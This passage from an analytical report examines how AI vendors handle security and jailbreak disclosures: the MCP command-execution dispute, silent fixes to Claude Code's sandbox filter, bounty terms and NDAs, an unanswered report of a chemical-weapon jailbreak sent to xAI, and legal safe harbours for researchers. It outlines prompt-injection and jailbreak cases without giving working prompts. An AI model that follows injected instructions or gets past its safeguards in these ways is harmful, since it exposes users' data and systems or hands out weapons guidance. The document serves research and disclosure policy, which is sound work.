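Four of the posts concerned Windsurf, another coding tool, but the publicity did not make its maker respond reliably to vulnerability reports. The following spring, a researcher told Assured (2026) that Windsurf's security team had not answered his team's report and that the issue remained unpatched.

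### Vulnerability or accepted risk

Vendors don't always agree that they have anything to fix. A column from The Register, which ThreatCluster reproduced in April 2026, complained that AI vendors call security flaws in their products "expected behavior" or a "by-design risk". Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) describes vendors who exclude prompt injection, user error and browser problems from the scope of their security programmes. Scope varies by company. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, by Piao, Li and Woods, compares the policies of 264 AI vendors.

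The two sides set out their positions most fully in a dispute over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting agents to tools and data. A program can connect to an MCP tool by starting it with a command on the same machine. Researchers at OX Security found that the official code would run any command it received, even if the command didn't start a working tool. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports that the researchers used this to run commands on six live services belonging to companies with paying customers.

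Anthropic told OX that this was not a valid vulnerability because it required "explicit user permission" to change a file. LangChain, whose software for building agents uses MCP, also said the behaviour was expected. On this view, a tool that starts programs has to be able to run commands, people who approve a command accept what it does, and developers who build products on MCP must decide whose commands those products will run.

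OX replied that "developers are not security engineers". The researchers argued that tens of thousands of developers use and trust Anthropic's official code, and they can't all be expected to find and fix the same weakness themselves. They said Anthropic could make the protocol safer for everyone with a single fix.

Anthropic's argument is sound for a programmer who sets up a tool on their own laptop. Typing a command into a terminal carries the same risk, and that isn't considered a vulnerability in the terminal. The argument is much weaker for a company that lets customers add tools through a website, because the company's server then runs commands that strangers supplied and the company hasn't approved. Many of those companies were at fault for allowing this, but OX has a good case that the default made the mistake easy to make.

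Anthropic's own figures also count against relying on approval, because if people accept 93% of the requests they see, a click on "Allow" is poor evidence that they understood the risk. In the calendar attack, The Decoder reports that no confirmation dialog appeared. A user who connects a calendar and an extension that runs programs has not necessarily agreed to let the text of a calendar entry determine which programs run.

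In other cases, the vendor's argument is stronger. Anthropic rejected Armadin's report on Cowork because the attacker must already be able to run code on the victim's computer. The sandbox is meant to protect the computer from the agent, and someone who can already run code there can often steal files without using Cowork. Armadin's finding is a narrower problem than an attacker getting in from outside, but it still matters to companies that monitor their staff's machines, because security software may not detect what happens inside a virtual machine.

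In the MCP dispute, Anthropic left the protocol unchanged but updated its security policy to say that developers should use this kind of connection with caution and were responsible for securing it. It is unclear from ITPro's account whether publication or the earlier private report prompted the update. OX also made more than 30 disclosures to the makers of affected products, which led to ten CVE numbers and helped get many projects patched.

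Publication could reach the many developers OX had no means of contacting individually, and it gave them specific steps to take, such as blocking this type of connection by default or accepting only a fixed list of commands. Such guidance is valuable when the vendor has said it won't change the underlying code, because developers have no fix to wait for and secrecy would only keep them from protecting their own products.

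Security Boulevard proposes an agreed division of responsibility, like the one cloud companies and their customers worked out when businesses first moved to the cloud. This would suit the MCP dispute, where both the protocol's maker and the product's developer can reduce the risk. It would help less with the Dispatch researchers' remaining complaint, which concerns a decision that Anthropic can't share with its customers. Weizman says that two other Claude features let the web direct an agent on the user's computer by design, and that extensions could attack them in the same way, though his write-up includes no test of those features. If he is right, Anthropic will have to decide whether being signed in to a website counts as permission to run commands.

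### Silent fixes and missing CVE numbers

Whether users hear about a flaw often depends on how the vendor responds to the report. When the vendor accepts it, the usual disclosure process can still work. The security company Cyata reported three flaws in Anthropic's Git MCP server, a tool that lets agents handle code repositories, and Anthropic fixed them, though the fix took about six months. TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws* lists a CVE number for each flaw and identifies the safe version. The table compares this case with five others.

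| Case | Reported | Vendor's answer | Published | Fixed | CVE number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Git tool for MCP | June 2025 | Accepted and repaired | After the fix | December 2025 | Three | TechRadar |
| Commands run through MCP | Before publication | Expected behaviour | By May 2026 | Protocol unchanged, guidance revised | Ten across OX's reports | ITPro |
| Comment and Control (Anthropic, Google, GitHub) | Before publication | All three paid bounties | By mid-April 2026 | No advisory | None | VibecodedThis |
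| Claude Code's network filter | 3 April 2026 | Duplicate, already fixed | By 20 May 2026 | 31 March 2026 | None | SecurityWeek |
| Claude Cowork for Windows | 20 March 2026 | Not a security issue | 1 July 2026 | No fix reported | None reported | SiliconANGLE |
| Claude Dispatch | 14 May 2026 | Valid, but a duplicate | 4 November 2026 | Not by 6 November 2026 | None reported | The Hacker News |

All six cases involve Anthropic, alone or with others, so we can't tell from them whether it handles reports better or worse than its rivals. A report marked "duplicate" can describe a flaw that has already been fixed or one that still puts users at risk. Anthropic had already shipped a fix when it gave Guan that answer, but the Dispatch researchers got the same answer about a flaw that stayed open for months.

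Guan's main complaint was that Anthropic had not properly notified users. The flaw in Claude Code's filter had existed since the sandbox became generally available on 20 October 2025, and Anthropic neither assigned it a CVE number nor mentioned the fix in its release notes. Companies use CVE numbers to check whether their software has known flaws. Without one, a security team may not realise that an old version is dangerous, or that the team should look for signs of data stolen in the months before the update.

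Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its staff had found and fixed the problem before Guan reported it. That is a fair reason to deny him credit for the fix, but it doesn't answer his complaint on behalf of users, who were exposed for more than five months regardless of who found the flaw first. OECD's *Claude Code AI Sandbox Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Developer Data* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, notes no confirmed exploitation, though people who never learned that the filter had failed had little reason to look for any.

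Anthropic did not announce the fix, but put it in a public code repository on 27 March, four days before shipping it in Claude Code. Anyone following the repository could study the change before users received it. Project Zero now assumes that attackers can turn a patch into a working attack almost at once, so a silent fix like this may hide the flaw from customers better than from attackers.

Another researcher had found that the same sandbox allowed all outgoing traffic when it was set to block all of it. Anthropic fixed that flaw on 26 November 2025. The flaw has a CVE number, but the number refers to a software library inside Claude Code. Guan says most users don't know the library exists, and nobody warned them that their sandbox had in effect been off.

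VibecodedThis reports in *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments* that all three vendors paid for the Comment and Control finding but issued neither CVE numbers nor advisories. This may be because a CVE entry usually identifies the safe version, and no version of these agents is immune to prompt injection. But the flaws Rehberger found in Claude Code and GitHub Copilot did get CVE numbers, and the Copilot flaw let an attacker run programs through prompt injection. A vendor can assign a number to the specific attack route it has closed without claiming to have fixed the underlying weakness. If it issues neither a number nor an advisory, the researcher's own post may be the only warning customers get.

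## Why researchers publish instead of reporting to the company

A researcher can report a flaw privately only if the company has a way to receive the report, and many AI companies don't. Piao and colleagues looked for reporting channels at 264 AI vendors drawn from product lists by the market research firm Gartner. They checked each vendor's website, the main bug bounty platforms, web search results and security.txt, a standard website file that explains how to report a flaw. They found no reporting channel for 96 vendors (36%), not even a contact address for security problems.

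The other 168 vendors varied widely in what they offered. Of all 264, 40% ran a bug bounty, about 16% took reports without paying for them, and another 21 vendors gave little more than an email address. Only 48 vendors (18%) explicitly mentioned AI flaws. Piao and colleagues revised the study in January 2026 but tracked policy changes only to August 2025, so their figures exclude the newest programmes.

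Vendors whose disclosure policies don't mention AI may still accept reports about it. The company behind the coding tool Cursor, for example, has fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code, although its policy doesn't mention AI. But a researcher can't know in advance how a vendor will respond, and has to decide whether to spend days writing a report that it may not accept.

### Which flaws the companies accept

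Piao and colleagues also counted how often the policies that mention AI accept or exclude each kind of flaw. Two of the researchers separately classified the same 100 passages and agreed closely, scoring 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement. The table gives their counts for seven kinds of flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data the attacker shouldn't see | 9 | 0 |
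| Actions the attacker has no authority to take | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model or its secrets (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| False statements by the model (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small because few policies go into this much detail, but the pattern is clear. Vendors accept reports of flaws that break an ordinary security rule, such as a limit on who may read a customer's data, but mostly exclude jailbreaks. They are therefore much more likely to consider a report showing that a jailbreak exposes another user's files than one showing that the model will explain how to make a weapon.

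This order suits security teams, which know how to fix data leaks, but it doesn't match the harms the public hears about. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents involving these vendors in a public database, but only 5% of the vendors accepted reports about such problems. The database relies on the press and volunteers, so it probably misses technical attacks that nobody noticed, but the gap is so wide that this is unlikely to explain all of it.

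Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three groups by their attitude to AI reports:

- Proactive vendors (46) explain how to report AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, actively encourage such reports, and 29 simply add AI products or flaws to their existing lists. The other eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, direct AI reports to a separate channel that pays nothing.
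- Silent vendors (115) have a reporting channel but have not updated their policies to deal with AI.
- Restrictive vendors (103) are the 96 without any channel, plus seven that reject AI reports outright. Tripadvisor is one of the seven.

Even companies in the most welcoming group may exclude jailbreaks, as Google and Meta both do.

### Current terms at five AI developers

OpenAI pays for one narrow kind of jailbreak. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), opened in April 2026, offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made the GPT-5.5 model answer five biological safety questions from an empty chat without triggering moderation. heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety* adds that participants could test only the Codex desktop app, and only from 28 April to 27 July.

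On 9 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the bounty would become a permanent private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward. OpenAI (2025) had already applied the same confidentiality agreement to a round in July 2025.

Through its closed *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), Anthropic similarly seeks universal jailbreaks that get detailed information about biological threats past its classifiers. Participants receive free access to a copy of the newest model with its safeguards on, and a set of harmful questions to test on it. The top reward has risen each year. It was $15,000 in 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), and Anthropic (2025) raised it to $25,000 the following year.

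Anthropic also has two open channels on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for many companies. One is a security bounty for flaws in Anthropic's code and infrastructure, and Anthropic last changed its terms in May 2026. The other, newer channel accepts reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic announced it when the model returned after its suspension, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the channel's conditions.

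| Programme | Who can take part | Payment | Who judges the report | What the finder may publish | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological jailbreaks | Applicants OpenAI accepts | $50,000, less for partial success | OpenAI | Nothing without consent | OpenAI, Barton-Cooper and Gleave |
| Anthropic, biological jailbreaks | Applicants Anthropic accepts | Up to $35,000 | Anthropic, at its sole discretion | That they took part, but no jailbreak, even a fixed one, without consent | Anthropic |
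| Anthropic, cybersecurity jailbreaks | Anyone | None | Anthropic | The finding, once they have agreed the timing | Barton-Cooper and Gleave |
| Anthropic, security flaws | Anyone not under US sanctions | Varies | Anthropic | The finding, after Anthropic's written confirmation | Anthropic |

Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its security bounty and asks people to email them to the company instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to disclose a weapons-related jailbreak. That slightly overstates the problem in Anthropic's case, since researchers can email the company. But an email brings no payment and no promise of an answer, and Anthropic gives a different address in its responsible disclosure policy than it does for the bounty.

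The terms for ordinary security flaws are more favorable to researchers. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, supports the finder's right to publish, and says it will never stop anyone from reporting a similar flaw to another company. However, it asks finders to reveal nothing, not even that the flaw exists, until it confirms in writing. It sets no deadline for that confirmation, although it does set deadlines for other vendors when it reports flaws to them.

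Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cybersecurity jailbreaks than biological ones because of outside pressure, not because they are less dangerous. The American government had reacted to a cybersecurity jailbreak, so Anthropic had to show that it could handle the next one. The timing supports this explanation. Anthropic could answer that biological jailbreaks are riskier to discuss, because a dangerous recipe stays dangerous after the model stops giving it out. That would be a good reason to keep the model's answers secret, but a weak reason to forbid someone from saying that a jailbreak once existed.

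The other three developers don't pay for jailbreaks at all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks and other problems with model content from their disclosure programmes. SpaceXAI gives an email address for such problems, and Google relies on the feedback buttons in its products.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback buttons, which let a user give an answer a thumbs-down and mark it as unsafe, but they got no acknowledgement. Google also has a form for reporting unlawful content, but warns that filling it in doesn't guarantee any action. Neither the buttons nor the form has a place to describe a method, so Google might learn that its model gave one bad answer, but not how someone could get many more.

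### The dispute over NDAs

There are good reasons for some secrecy. Anthropic's test questions are harmful, and in the 2025 round participants attacked classifiers that Anthropic had not yet released. A participant who published the questions, or a working prompt, could help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but object that the NDAs go much further than the danger requires.

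One of their complaints is that the secrecy never ends. Anthropic's terms require it even after the fix, when attackers can no longer use the prompt on the repaired model. By then, the public has the most to learn from the finding and attackers have the least to gain, unless the same prompt still works on a competitor's model. Another complaint, from Barton-Cooper and Gleave, is that it is unclear whether participants may warn that competitor. If they may not, the NDA protects one company's users but leaves the competitor's users exposed to the same attack.

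The rules can also stop researchers from discussing rejected reports, because an NDA that covers all findings includes those the company declined to pay for. It is hard to see why discussing a finding would be dangerous if it was too minor to earn a reward. Users of the forum Hacker News, who mostly criticised OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty, also objected that participants have no recourse if OpenAI turns them down.

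Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and sees no reason to accept such secrecy just to tell a company about its own flaws, perhaps for no pay. Her objection is strongest for people who have already found a jailbreak in a public chatbot. They have everything they need to publish it, and by signing they would give up that freedom for the chance of a reward, whereas people who want to test an unreleased system get access in return for signing.

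Admission by invitation is easier to defend. When Anthropic started its jailbreak bounty in 2024, it said a small group would let it refine the process and give each participant timely feedback. It also said it planned to open the programme more widely. Two years later, participants still had to apply, but could do so at any time.

### The dispute over excluding jailbreaks

Piao and colleagues collected vendors' reasons for rejecting reports about AI. Eight vendors said such findings had too little demonstrable effect on security, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said the results were hard to reproduce. Meta, for instance, excludes findings that "cannot consistently be reproduced".

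Google says it excludes jailbreaks because each one affects only the session of the person who carries it out, and because stopping them completely may be impossible. The first reason holds when a user tricks a chatbot into writing insults, because nobody else sees them unless the user passes them on. It doesn't hold for instructions that help someone attack other people, because the victims are outside the session.

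OpenAI has made a version of the second argument, saying that problems with a model's content don't suit a bug bounty because they are not separate flaws that the company can fix directly. Zou and his colleagues' jailbreak-finding program partly supports this, because no single fix could stop it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that companies can usually fix a particular jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. This can be true even if no model will ever resist every attack. Ordinary software will never be free of bugs either, and vendors still pay for reports of individual ones. OpenAI now offers $50,000 for a biological jailbreak, which also counts against its argument.

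A better argument for excluding jailbreaks is that an open bounty for all of them would attract too many trivial reports. A company can avoid that by accepting only jailbreaks that lead to serious harm, as Anthropic and OpenAI do for biology. Other dangerous subjects still lack such programmes, and some companies have none at all.

### Barton-Cooper's unanswered report to xAI

Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, tried to use one of these informal channels. In October 2025 he had a universal jailbreak that worked on an xAI model, so he wrote to the company's safety email address, where its bounty programme directs people to report problems with models.

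His email contained screenshots of several very harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given clear, step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply. He and Gleave published their article about ten months later, on 3 August 2026.

This is one person's account, in an article that argues for better reporting channels, and outsiders can't check whether the guidance would have worked. xAI may also have read the email and changed the model without telling him. Still, Barton-Cooper did what a company would want from a finder. He used the address xAI gave, hid the dangerous details, and didn't post the prompt, and he gained nothing from doing so.

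Researchers with contacts at AI developers have only a slightly easier time. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, has contacts at several. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, these developers listen to it but dispute how serious its findings are and set their own timetable for fixes. Both also say they have needed personal contacts to get findings to the right team. A pseudonymous outsider without contacts can only write to the company's email address.

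### What researchers gain by publishing

The best-documented motive for publishing is to put public pressure on the company to fix the vulnerability. Rehberger stated this motive openly. Mindgard says it heard from Moonshot only after the BBC asked for comment, and researchers who see this happen learn that a company may answer a journalist when it hasn't answered their emails.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave name this motive alongside two others, retaliation and the wish for attention. Most researchers need recognition for their work, so "attention" is an unkind word for it. Without publishing, an academic has no paper and a freelancer has nothing to show the next client. Participants in Anthropic's closed programme can say that they took part but not what they found. Anthropic may publish their submissions indefinitely without owing them anything further.

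Publication also settles who found something first, because a public post carries a date that everyone can see. Anthropic's security bounty rewards only the first of several matching reports, and the finder has to trust the company about which one that was. Anthropic told both Guan and the researchers who reported the Dispatch flaw that it already knew about their findings. That may well have been true both times, but they could not check.

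Researchers who want credit can still warn the vendor before they publish. Zou's team told the companies first, published the whole method and got full credit for it. But such researchers can't accept a reporting channel that never lets them publish.

Money gives most researchers only a weak reason to report privately, even though posting a prompt on X pays nothing. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes an eight-level contest with 339 participants. Four teams won a total of $55,000, which averages about $162 per participant. One of the four had a jailbreak that worked on all eight levels, and another had one that nearly did.

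Those odds come from a contest, and a researcher who already has a working jailbreak would do better. Even then, most kinds of jailbreak have no bounty, and researchers earn nothing for AI flaws that vendors exclude. They are not generally underpaid for the AI flaws that vendors accept. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounties with public rates for AI flaws, and 29 of them paid at least as much as for comparable ordinary flaws.

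Anthropic's security bounty may pay $100 for a report that leads only to a change in the documentation, which is roughly what happened in the MCP dispute. A researcher who believes that tens of thousands of developers are at risk will probably not stay quiet for that amount.

Some researchers publish because they think the public should know. Kuszmar uses his jailbreaks to argue that the industry should slow down and be more open, and a confidential report can't serve that purpose. Others object to signing an NDA. One Hacker News user wrote that the GPT-5.5 bounty matched their interests but that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". A few forum comments don't show how common this view is, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave also say that many jailbreakers choose to publish on X rather than keep their findings confidential.

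Curiosity and play explain why people look for jailbreaks better than why they publish them. Participants in Anthropic's contest had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model, an average of nearly 900 each, and almost none of them won a prize. Some must have enjoyed the puzzle and others were presumably hoping for the money, but the figures don't distinguish between these motives. People can still enjoy solving a puzzle when an NDA prevents them from publishing the solution. Curiosity leads to publication mainly because people who enjoy a puzzle have no strong reason to fill in an application form first.

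Barton-Cooper and Gleave take their example of retaliation from ordinary software. They cite an independent researcher who published six Microsoft vulnerabilities, and link the episode to vendors that make legal threats or break their commitments. None of the AI cases is as clear an example of retaliation. Kuszmar complained publicly about Anthropic after, by his account, it failed to answer him, but he had already been publishing jailbreaks for more than a year.

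Security firms have a commercial motive to publish, since revealing a flaw in a famous product advertises the firm. A closed bounty is a bad deal for them because the NDA would prevent the publicity, and the reward is small compared with a contract with a large customer. But marketing doesn't explain why anyone would publish early. Forever Security waited 174 days and still got press coverage. If anything, a firm that wants large companies to trust it has a reason to notify the vendor first.

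### Why a company might not answer

A company that admits to a serious jailbreak damages its own reputation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers like to advertise that outside testers failed to break their models. The same developers decide how serious each new jailbreak is, so they have a reason to underrate it. Higher bounties are not good evidence against this, because an NDA lets the company buy the information without the embarrassment.

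Legal liability may also matter. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting the risks of its models, because someone harmed by a model could later use the record to prove negligence. On this theory, a company that never replies to a jailbreak report leaves less of a record to use against it in court. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to advanced AI, then withdrew its support after a public backlash. Anthropic had lobbied against the bill from the start.

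The testimony shows that OpenAI worries about liability, but it doesn't show that any company ignores reports for this reason. Ignoring reports could also fail to protect a company. Barton-Cooper has the email he sent and the automatic reply, so if someone later used the same jailbreak to cause harm, a lawyer could show that the warning had arrived. A company might look worse for ignoring a warning than for recording it and acting on it.

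A simpler explanation is that reports take a lot of work to review. Someone has to read each one, reproduce it and decide whether it matters. For a weapons jailbreak, that person needs to know enough biology or chemistry to tell a real recipe from a plausible fake. AI has added to this work by making reports easier to write. Anthropic now reserves the right to close false or theoretical reports generated by an AI system or automated scanner, and it requires a working demonstration with each submission.

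The number of jailbreaks adds to the problem. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. At Anthropic's maximum rate, a hundred would cost $3.5 million. The rule that a jailbreak must be novel limits the cost, but staff then have to decide which of a hundred similar prompts are new.

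A large company can afford to triage vulnerability reports. To limit the cost, it can fairly reply slowly, group similar reports and refuse trivial ones, but cost doesn't excuse failing to read a report about chemical weapons sent to the address the company gave out, if that is what happened at xAI.

### A worked comparison

A simple calculation shows how these terms might look to a purely self-interested researcher. Suppose the researcher has a universal jailbreak that gets past GPT-5.6's biological safeguards and also works on another company's model. They could submit it to OpenAI's bounty, make a coordinated report through CERT/CC, or post the whole method today.

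The published bounty is $50,000, but the researcher might not get it. OpenAI could reject the application, judge the jailbreak incomplete or already have the same one. The calculation assumes a one-in-four chance of the full reward, so the bounty is worth $12,500 on average. It also assumes no legal cost, since OpenAI would have authorised the testing.

CERT/CC is assumed to pay nothing and to publish after 50 days, the longest notice it gave any company in the Inception case. The assumed chance that someone else publishes the same jailbreak during that time and takes the credit is 20%. Legal or account trouble is assumed to cost the researcher an average of $1,000 for the coordinated report and $3,000 for immediate publication. V is the value of full public credit to the researcher in future work.

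| | Bounty with NDA | Coordinated report | Immediate publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pay | $12,500 (assumed odds) | $0 | $0 |
| Credit | None | 0.8 × V (assumed) | V |
| Delay before publication | No end date | 50 days | None |
| Legal and account costs (assumed) | $0 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Total | $12,500 | 0.8V − $1,000 | V − $3,000 |

The bounty is the best choice if credit is worth less than $15,500, and immediate publication is best if credit is worth more. The coordinated report is never the best choice. It beats immediate publication only when credit is worth less than $10,000, and at that level the bounty is worth more than either.

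The result changes when there is no bounty, as with a jailbreak on a subject that OpenAI's bounties don't cover. A coordinated report then becomes the best choice for researchers whose credit is worth less than $10,000, while immediate publication is still best for everyone else. The researchers with the most to gain from a reputation are therefore the hardest to persuade to wait.

A small payment would make a large difference because the researcher wouldn't have to give up the credit to receive it. If the researcher could count on $5,000 for a coordinated report and could still publish afterwards, coordinated reporting would be the best option for any V between about $10,600 and $35,000, though the exact figures depend on the assumptions. Anthropic's cybersecurity channel already lets researchers publish afterwards but doesn't pay them.

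The calculation leaves out the harm that a published jailbreak could do to other people. A conscientious researcher would count it, and for a working biological jailbreak it could outweigh every amount in the table. Barton-Cooper evidently considered something like this, since he kept his prompt private even after ten months without an answer.

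## Legal risk and safe harbour

The worked comparison included $3,000 for the legal and account trouble that immediate publication might bring. That figure combines very different risks. A company can close an account in seconds without going to court. Lawsuits and prosecutions are much less likely but could harm a researcher far more.

| Risk | Who acts | What the researcher can lose | Can a promise by the company remove it? |
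|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of the terms of use | The company | The account, money already paid, access needed for other work | Yes |
| Civil claim | The company, or someone else affected by the test | Damages and lawyers' fees | Only the company's own claims |
| Criminal charge | A prosecutor | A fine, a criminal record or prison | Not directly |

Hacking laws mostly punish access without permission, so a hacking charge is very hard to bring when a company has authorised the research in advance. But the company's permission does not protect researchers from laws against possessing certain material.

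### American law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), the main American hacking law, prohibits accessing a computer without authorization or going beyond the access one has. Prosecutors can bring charges under it. Companies can also sue, but in most cases only if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, but not when they misuse access they have.

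Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot through an ordinary account has a good defence, since the company let them send prompts and objected only to the content. A sandbox exploit that reaches another customer's files looks much more like conventional hacking. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) caution that the legal analysis of attacks on AI models is complex. Their evidence that the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) threatens researchers comes mostly from security research outside AI. Their one AI example is OpenAI's attempt to get a copyright suit by The New York Times dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

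In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The policy covers people who test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to improve security or safety. It doesn't bind companies or state prosecutors, and the department can withdraw it.

Jailbreakers also can't be sure that they are looking for a "security flaw". A prompt injection that steals files clearly exploits one, but a chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent may only have a safety problem. HackerOne asked the department to explain how the policy applies to AI. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

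Copyright law adds a separate risk, because Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets companies sue people who get around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and one already exists for security research. In 2023 a petitioner asked for another that would let researchers investigate bias in generative AI, and supporters wanted it to cover AI red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws) more generally.

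In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress rejected the request for an exemption from section 1201, on the Copyright Office's recommendation. The Office found that researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms, including the power to suspend accounts, which an exemption wouldn't change. The decision left researchers without guaranteed protection under copyright law, though it didn't make jailbreaking illegal. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

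### British and European law

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime with a maximum sentence of two years. Parliament included no defence for good-faith research, so researchers have had to rely on the owner's permission or on prosecutors' judgment. In May, *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly briefing on disclosure law, reported that a National Security Bill would reform the Act and protect roughly 300 researchers. If that number is right, the reform would cover a small professional group and probably wouldn't protect a hobbyist who jailbreaks chatbots.

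EU countries have separate criminal laws, but a 2013 directive requires them all to punish people who break through a security measure to enter a computer system without permission, except in minor cases. It is unclear whether a model's trained refusals count as such a measure when the user is allowed to use the chatbot. A later directive, NIS2, requires each country to appoint a coordinator for vulnerability reports, but it doesn't give researchers immunity.

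Belgium has protected good-faith researchers since 2023, and Portugal added a similar exemption in December 2025. Both laws require the researcher to report the flaw. Belgium's also forbids publishing it without the national cybersecurity centre's agreement, and a researcher who does so loses the protection.

### The argument for a safe harbour

Because the law gives so little certainty, Longpre and his colleagues want AI companies to offer a safe harbour, which is a promise or rule that good-faith research will not lead to legal action or account bans. They argue that outside testing is valuable because a company's own staff are too few and too alike to anticipate every problem that users around the world will meet, and they have an interest in good results. Zou's automatic jailbreaks and Rehberger's month of agent flaws are good evidence of that value.

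The next premise is that the companies' rules forbid tests that safety research needs. In early 2024 the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection and Midjourney prohibited jailbreaks and other ways around safeguards. A rule against asking for dangerous content applies both to someone who wants the content and to someone checking whether the model will produce it. The companies often expressed support for independent research in their documents, but didn't explain there when a test would be acceptable.

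The argument also depends on whether enforcement, or the fear of it, deters researchers. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check how many suspensions there were or whether the companies reversed them.

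The exception is Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the proposal. In January 2024 he and Gary Marcus published evidence that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. Midjourney suspended him repeatedly, without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so repeated suspensions can quickly cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and it made new accounts hard to open by blocking credit cards and email addresses. Midjourney also changed its terms to warn users whose copyright infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

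The evidence of wider deterrence comes from informal conversations with other researchers. Some chose milder tests than they would have liked, or told only close contacts what they had found. In a talk published by FAR.AI, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that people also worry about their chances of getting a job at the companies they test.

Longpre and colleagues admit that this sample is skewed because it leaves out everyone who was too worried to do the research. They also say OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly. The evidence shows that the fear exists, but not how much research it has prevented. Researchers can avoid the account risk by testing a model they can download, such as Meta's Llama, but they learn nothing that way about the safeguards around a hosted chatbot.

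Companies' existing safe harbours still left researchers at legal risk. They mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as those that let an attacker break into someone's account. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith, so a researcher could follow every rule and still not know whether the safe harbour applied.

Under the proposal's legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue, treat good-faith research as authorised under the CFAA, and waive any terms that forbid it. Under the technical safe harbour, it would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would offer an appeal and reinstate anyone it had wrongly suspended. Researchers would have to avoid harming users, report flaws promptly, and keep details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

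These conditions follow the norms of coordinated disclosure. The proposal would protect Barton-Cooper, who reported his jailbreak to xAI and kept the prompt private, but not someone who posts a working prompt on launch day. It would make private reporting safer, but not quicker or better paid.

### Whether bad actors could claim the same protection

Longpre and colleagues argue that claiming to be a researcher would not protect a criminal caught asking for a weapon recipe, because the protection depends on what people do. Anyone who a court later found had broken the law or ignored the disclosure rules would not qualify. They take this reasoning from an earlier proposal to protect research on social media.

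The reply is convincing for lawsuits, because the company could still sue and the researcher would have to justify their actions. It is less convincing for decisions about accounts, because a company may have to act on a suspicious account within minutes, and a dangerous answer cannot be taken back in a later review.

Longpre and his colleagues offer two ways around this objection. Universities or non-profits could vet researchers beforehand and take responsibility for any misuse traced to their access keys, though this would probably exclude many pseudonymous jailbreakers. Or the company could suspend the account at once and let the researcher appeal, preferably to an independent reviewer. An honest researcher would still lose some working time, but a criminal would gain almost nothing compared with today, since the account would stay closed until an appeal succeeded. The objection would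 defeat a promise never to suspend anyone, but the proposal doesn't ask companies to make one.

### What the companies have promised since

OpenAI responded first, extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the proposal. Longpre and colleagues thought the limits remained ambiguous, and hobbyists would have trouble claiming the protection for academic research. A year later, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that still no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators.

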